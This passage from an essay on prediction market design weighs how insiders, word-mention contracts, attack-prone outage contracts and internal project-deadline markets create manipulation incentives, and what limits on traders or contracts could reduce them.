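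Excluding members and staff would make the forecast somewhat less accurate in the last few days, when the bank is about to announce the answer anyway. It would also protect people who do hedge. In an article from the Tippie College of Business (2026), Tom Rietz, a finance professor on the board of the Iowa Electronic Market, welcomes insiders' information but warns that they can profit at hedgers' expense.

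The proposals conflict over **contracts on whether a word will be said on an earnings call**. Macey and Enriques consider such contracts easy to manipulate, yet they would make exceptions when the stakes are very low, and suggest leaving the choice to exchanges when manipulation could do no public harm. Kalshi could use those exceptions to defend the Coinbase contract. Turk and colleagues would punish an executive who bet on a word and then said it, but that rule would not have applied to Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, who read out the list of words but is not known to have bet on them.

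A better question would be whether at least 25 of 50 large companies will mention layoffs on their calls this quarter. If each company is equally likely to mention them or not, an executive who knows nothing about the other calls has only about an 11% chance of deciding the result. Workers and investors would learn nothing about Coinbase from the price, but they might learn something about the economy.

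The outage is the most dangerous case because the losses fall on people who never traded. Suppose Yes trades at 2 cents, each trader may hold 500 contracts, and an attack costs $5,000. One trader could gain only $490, which is less than the attack costs, but 100 traders with full positions would gain $49,000 together and could pay for the attack by contributing $50 each. To prevent this, the exchange would have to limit the total number of contracts to about 5,000, and a market that small would attract little research.

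Punishing an attacker later doesn't help a shop that couldn't take payments that day, and investigators may never identify the attacker. Refusing to list the contract is the best answer here. A shop that loses $5,000 a day when its payment site fails could still insure against that loss, and it wouldn't profit from an attack because the insurer would pay no more than the shop had lost. The company that runs the site can ask its engineers about weak points without giving strangers a reason to attack the site.

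### When the best-informed people control the deadline

Company projects are harder because the engineers who know whether a project will be late are often the ones who can delay it. If the company excludes them, it must rely on guesses from people in sales and accounting. Hanson notes that companies running serious internal markets often give all participants the money they bet. The company then also controls how much each person can win.

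Applying insurable interest to the trader instead of the contract can help here. Suppose an engineer will receive a $2,000 bonus if the project finishes on time, and she holds 1,000 contracts that each pay $1 if it is late. She still prefers to finish on time, because the bonus is $1,000 more than the contracts would pay. This is true whatever she paid for the contracts, since that money is gone either way, and whether she controls the whole schedule or only a small part of it. With more than 2,000 contracts she would prefer a delay, like a homeowner whose house is insured against fire for more than it is worth.

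The company can therefore let each engineer bet on a delay up to some fraction of her bonus. If such a contract costs 10 cents and she thinks the chance of a delay is 60%, buying 1,000 gives her an expected profit of $500, which is a good reason to reveal bad news she might otherwise keep from her manager. However, the bet also cuts her reward for punctuality from $2,000 to $1,000. The company could restore it by raising the bonus, but paying everyone who could cause a delay soon becomes expensive, as Shi and colleagues found for rules that never reward harm.

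A stricter company could let engineers bet only on finishing on time, much as US rules stop executives from betting against their own company's shares. Managers could then take a lack of buyers as a sign that the project may be late. That would be a weaker signal than a purchase, since engineers may be too busy to bet. Those who did bet might also cut corners to meet the deadline.

Engineers may also care about what the company does with the forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that the usual scoring rules assume experts have no such interest, which is often false in corporate markets. An engineer who expects managers to cancel a late project may stay silent to keep her job, even if she could make $500 by speaking up.

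The forecast can also change the result. If the price shows a 90% chance of delay, other teams may stop hurrying and make the delay more likely. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that ordinary scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events through their forecasts. Suppose the true probability of delay becomes whatever an expert states. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 if she states 50% but 0.09 if she states 90%, so she does better by making the delay likely than by leaving it in doubt. The paper also constructs a simple class of rules that removes this incentive, in a model that allows for audits.

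Hiding the price from the engineers would help with this problem. Hanson mentions mechanisms that do this to protect company secrets. Hiding the price would also make it harder for traders to coordinate as Alice and Bob did in Chakraborty and Das's model, where Bob could see from the price which vote Alice wanted. The managers would still see the forecast, but the engineers could no longer learn from one another's trades.

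A public exchange can use very few of these measures, because it doesn't know the size of an engineer's bonus and has to publish its prices. For a public contract on the same deadline, it should exclude the whole project team and accept a less accurate forecast. Analysts could still count shipments, and the company could allow employees outside the project to trade on what they know.
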